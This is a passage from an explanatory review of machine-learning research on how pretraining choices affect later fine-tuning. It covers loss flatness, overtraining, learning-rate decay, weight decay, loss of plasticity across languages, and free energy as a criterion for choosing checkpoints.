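The lookup table has the lowest possible loss and the worst results, because it represents a sentence only by the probabilities of its missing tokens.

These accuracies come from linear probing, which trains a new output layer while the rest of the network stays frozen. Probing measures how useful the existing features are, not how well the network can change them. The paper reports the same pattern with fine-tuning.

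The best predictor of results after fine-tuning was flatness, measured by the trace of the Hessian on the pretraining data. The trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, so a lower trace means a flatter loss. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7 percent, while the spoiled model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2 percent. Larger models also had flatter losses.

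Training can keep flattening a model after its loss stops improving. Language is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model has a gradient on each batch. Liu and colleagues proved that, under stochastic gradient descent with a very small learning rate, this noise moves the model along the set of lowest-loss parameters toward a smaller trace:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\tfrac14\,\nabla_\Gamma\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H(\theta)$$

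Here $\nabla_\Gamma$ is the gradient along that set, and one unit of time is $1/\eta^2$ steps, so halving the learning rate makes the drift take four times as many steps. A model can keep changing after its loss has stopped falling, as it does under weight decay in grokking.

The team proved that flatter solutions transfer better in one simple case, though they don't have to in general. In an artificial language of matching brackets, a model can fill in a missing bracket by counting the unmatched ones or by combining many random features. Counting is the flattest solution, and it also solves a later task on new bracket sequences.

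These experiments show that equally good predictors can differ, but they don't show how much language models trained on real text differ, because those models were far from their lowest possible loss.

### More pretraining, worse results

Language models trained on real text can also perform worse after fine-tuning as their pretraining loss improves. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens beat the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on assistant conversations, it scored up to 3 percent lower than the 2.3 trillion checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 percent lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Its results matched those of a checkpoint trained on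 1.5 trillion tokens.

The damage depended on the task. When the team fine-tuned the same model to answer questions about images, more pretraining kept improving its answers but also made it lose more of its earlier abilities. The team did not see overtraining in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one training run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had trained on more tokens and had a lower learning rate. To separate these two differences, the team trained new models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, with the learning rate falling to zero in every run.

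Adding the same amount of random noise to the finished models' weights did more harm to models with longer pretraining. As pretraining got longer, the loss after adding noise first fell, because the models were better to begin with, and then rose as the extra sensitivity outweighed the improvement. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

A linear network with two layers shows how this can happen. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ removes $\sigma^2$ of the squared error. But the weights that carry the feature also amplify noise in the other layer, which adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$, where $d$ is the width of the network and $\gamma$ is the size of the noise. The loss after adding noise therefore changes by

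$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma)\,\sigma$$

With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, a feature of strength 5 lowers that loss by 15, but a feature of strength 1 raises it by 1. The network learns its strongest features first, so longer pretraining eventually adds features weak enough to raise the loss once the weights are disturbed.

### Lower learning rates in fine-tuning

If overtrained models are too sensitive, smaller fine-tuning steps should help. Springer and colleagues tested this in models with 30 million parameters by choosing the learning rate that gave the best result on each new task. Even with these learning rates, the longest pretraining increased the loss on the original kind of text for four of six fine-tuning tasks, and on the new task itself for two.

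The outcome depends on how the best fine-tuning learning rate changes as pretraining continues. If it falls quickly, the smaller steps make up for the extra sensitivity and overtraining does no harm. If the new task still requires large steps, the model forgets more. Using a learning rate below the best one sometimes prevented the forgetting, but the model then learned the new task less well.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion parameters, at many learning rates and compared them at the same training loss on the new data. The models fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their earlier abilities, and their internal representations changed less.

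The proposed explanation is that doubling the length of a step doubles the change in the representations but less than doubles the reduction in loss. For a bowl-shaped loss, a step halfway to the minimum removes 75 percent of the excess loss, so doubling the step removes only the remaining 25 percent. The comparison uses training loss, so it doesn't show which learning rate performs best on new instructions.

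Overtraining therefore differs from the loss of trainability described earlier. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more plastic, because they learn new things and forget old ones more readily. Much of the damage is to what the model learned in pretraining, though OLMo-1B's lower AlpacaEval score shows that performance on the new task can fall too.

### Learning-rate decay in pretraining

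Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining because this reduces the validation loss. Rofin and colleagues argue that it also makes the model more sensitive. In many networks, curvature rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, the limit for stable gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$. Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises this limit from 200 to 2,000, which allows much higher curvature. This rule is unproven for large language models, since they train with Adam and usually see each example only once.

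SmolLM3-3B fits the argument. Its learning rate and sharpness were constant for most of pretraining. When the learning rate fell near the end, sharpness and the amount the model forgot in fine-tuning both rose steeply. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Springer and colleagues used almost the same test to measure sensitivity, so the two results support each other but don't identify two separate predictors.

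SmolLM3-3B is a single model, and many things change near the end of a training run. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran a controlled comparison. They pretrained models of the same design on the same data with different learning-rate schedules, then searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model. The table compares a constant learning rate with the best decaying schedule on each measure:

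| Model | Validation loss | Average score before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |

The models without decay were worse in every comparison before fine-tuning but better in all of them afterward. The gains are small, especially in the first row, but the same reversal appeared when the team added another stage of training before fine-tuning. They tuned the fine-tuning learning rate for each model, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the result.

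Models with decaying learning rates ended up two to three times as sharp. Sharper models also scored lower after fine-tuning. The correlation was −0.71 across only seven 1-billion-parameter models, and one that strong would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. As more direct evidence, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Rofin and colleagues, 2026) reports that deliberately reducing sharpness made models forget less.

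Learning-rate decay may not be the whole explanation. In the small models of Springer and colleagues, the learning rate always fell to zero, yet models trained on more tokens were more sensitive. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so those experiments don't fully separate the effect of decay from the effect of more tokens.

The length of pretraining alone is a poor predictor of results after fine-tuning. More pretraining improved those results in Liu and colleagues' experiments and worsened them in Springer and colleagues' experiments. In both, the flatter or less sensitive models did better.

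Low curvature on the old data mostly indicates that further training will do little damage to old abilities. It doesn't guarantee fast learning, however. Of the two toy networks with output $abx$, the sharper one learned much faster at a small learning rate.

### Weight decay in pretraining

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of weight decay while pretraining models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 20 or 140 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned each model on six reasoning tasks, five tests of language understanding and common sense, and one safety task. Weight decay stronger than the common default of 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning in all five groups of models, though extreme values such as 10 badly damaged pretraining.

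| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best weight decay for validation loss | Best weight decay for reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The team tested only three or four values in the 4-billion-parameter group and the group with 140 tokens per parameter, so the best values there are approximate.

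The last row shows the clearest reversal. The model trained with the default weight decay of 0.1 had the lowest validation loss, at 2.609, compared with 2.621 for 0.3 and 2.706 for 1.0, but the other two models did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model with a weight decay of 1.0 scored 56 percent on common-sense tests, compared with 61 percent for the default model. The team took the default model from an earlier study and trained the others themselves, so weight decay might not be the only difference between them.

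A poor choice of fine-tuning settings doesn't seem to explain the benefit of stronger weight decay in pretraining. Han and colleagues took the OLMo-2 models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and fine-tuned them with three learning rates, three batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay. Models pretrained with stronger weight decay did better both on average and when each model had its best settings. Smaller weights can raise the effective learning rate, but a sixfold range of learning rates did not remove the difference, which counts against this as a simple explanation. The team did not repeat the test on models pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter.

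They measured plasticity by the final score on the new task, so a higher score could come from better existing features or from a greater ability to change. One of their measurements suggests that features matter. A linear probe could identify a text's topic or sentiment more accurately when the model had been trained with stronger weight decay.

Stronger weight decay also reduced the rank of the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which, by about half at a strength of 1.0. Lower rank accompanied better results here, whereas in other experiments a falling rank of the activations or the Hessian often accompanied plasticity loss. Whether a high rank is a good sign therefore depends on which matrix is measured. The team calls these explanations correlational.

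### Learning a ninth language

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* tests more directly whether language models get worse at learning. The researchers trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and discarded the copy. They averaged the validation loss over this training, so a model that learned Vietnamese faster got a lower value.

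In most of the models, earlier languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. The largest, with 314 million parameters outside its token embeddings, improved by more than 1.5 percent. Eventually the trend reversed in all eight model sizes, and the reversal came later in larger models. The experimenters fitted the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the reversal, $T$, to the number of parameters, $P$:

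$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

Doubling the model's size delays the reversal by about 77 percent. The formula predicts a reversal after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The experimenters point out that these predictions are consistent with the overtraining effect appearing in OLMo-1B but not in the 7-billion-parameter models. However, the 7-billion-parameter prediction is for a model 22 times the size of their largest, and the formula fitted two of the eight model sizes poorly.

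The reversal is the point where learning stops improving, which can come long before the model learns worse than it did after the first cycle. The 27-million-parameter model reached that later point after training on about 320 billion tokens, or 475 billion when the experimenters mixed the eight languages instead of presenting them in turn. Abrupt changes of task can therefore speed up plasticity loss in language models, but it can also happen without them.

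Learning-rate decay can't explain these results, because the learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up in each block. The experimenters also reset the optimizer at every change of language, so stale running averages can't explain the results either. However, they chose each model's learning rate to suit its early training, so a different rate might have helped the later copies learn Vietnamese.

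Neither weight size nor the number of dormant units reliably tracked the decline in learning. In the 106-million-parameter model, learning began to get worse after the eighth cycle, but average weight size fell steadily from then until the twentieth. Dormant units accumulated in some models, mostly in single layers, and more than 95 percent of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model went dormant. The 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity than either of these, but its share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle, while its learning kept getting worse.

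### Free energy as a way to choose checkpoints

Flatness describes the curvature right at a checkpoint. Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, propose a measure called free energy that covers a whole neighborhood. It asks how many of the parameter settings near a checkpoint would do well on the new task:

$$F = -\log\int_{B} e^{-mK(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

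Here $B$ is the neighborhood, $m$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, $K(w)$ is how far the loss on the new task is above its lowest possible value, and $\varphi$ is a weighting chosen in advance. Many good settings nearby make the integral large and the free energy low. When $m$ is large, the free energy is approximately

$$F \approx mK^* + \lambda\log m$$

where $K^*$ is the lowest value of $K$ in the neighborhood. The number $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient, measures the complexity of the solution and is smaller when more of the surrounding settings work almost as well.

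This formula can favor a checkpoint with a higher loss. Suppose checkpoint A has $K^* = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 50$, while checkpoint B has $K^* = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 40$ (invented numbers):

| Fine-tuning examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 355 | 326 |
| 10,000 | 561 | 868 |

The best checkpoint depends on how much data fine-tuning will use. The simpler solution B is preferable with 1,000 examples, but A's lower loss matters more with 10,000.

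Developers often don't have the new task's data when they choose a checkpoint. Munn and Wei proved that a version of free energy computed on the pretraining data sets an upper bound on the free energy on the new task. The proof requires the pretraining data to cover everything that appears in the new task, so the result doesn't apply to a model that has seen only horses and must then classify cars. It also requires the solution to be no more complex on the new task than on the old one.

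They tested the idea on 18-layer image classifiers, pretraining them on 64 classes with various learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values, then fine-tuning them on 20 other classes. Training loss often ended at similar values and couldn't distinguish the networks, but those with lower free energy were more accurate after fine-tuning. The correlation between free energy and accuracy was −0.82 when fine-tuning used all the new data and −0.89 when it used five examples per class. For two other measures of a network's features, the correlations were −0.77 and −0.63 with all the data, and −0.44 and −0.19 with five examples per class.

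Fine-tuning in these tests lasted only 100 steps and mostly trained the output layer, with a smaller learning rate for the rest of the network. The results may therefore depend more on the quality of the existing features than on how easily the network could change them. The main comparison also leaves out the Hessian trace, a measure of flatness, so it doesn't show whether free energy predicts fine-tuning results better than flatness does.

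Like the Hessian trace, free energy can change when someone rescales a ReLU network without changing its outputs. Munn and Wei note that normalization layers and weight decay limit this problem in common networks. Estimating free energy also requires sampling many parameter settings around each checkpoint, which remains difficult for models with tens of billions of parameters. Instead of estimating it, Munn and Wei suggest adjusting training settings known to lower it. Higher learning rates lowered free energy in their classifiers, which is consistent with Yano and colleagues' finding that language models benefit from keeping the learning rate high.
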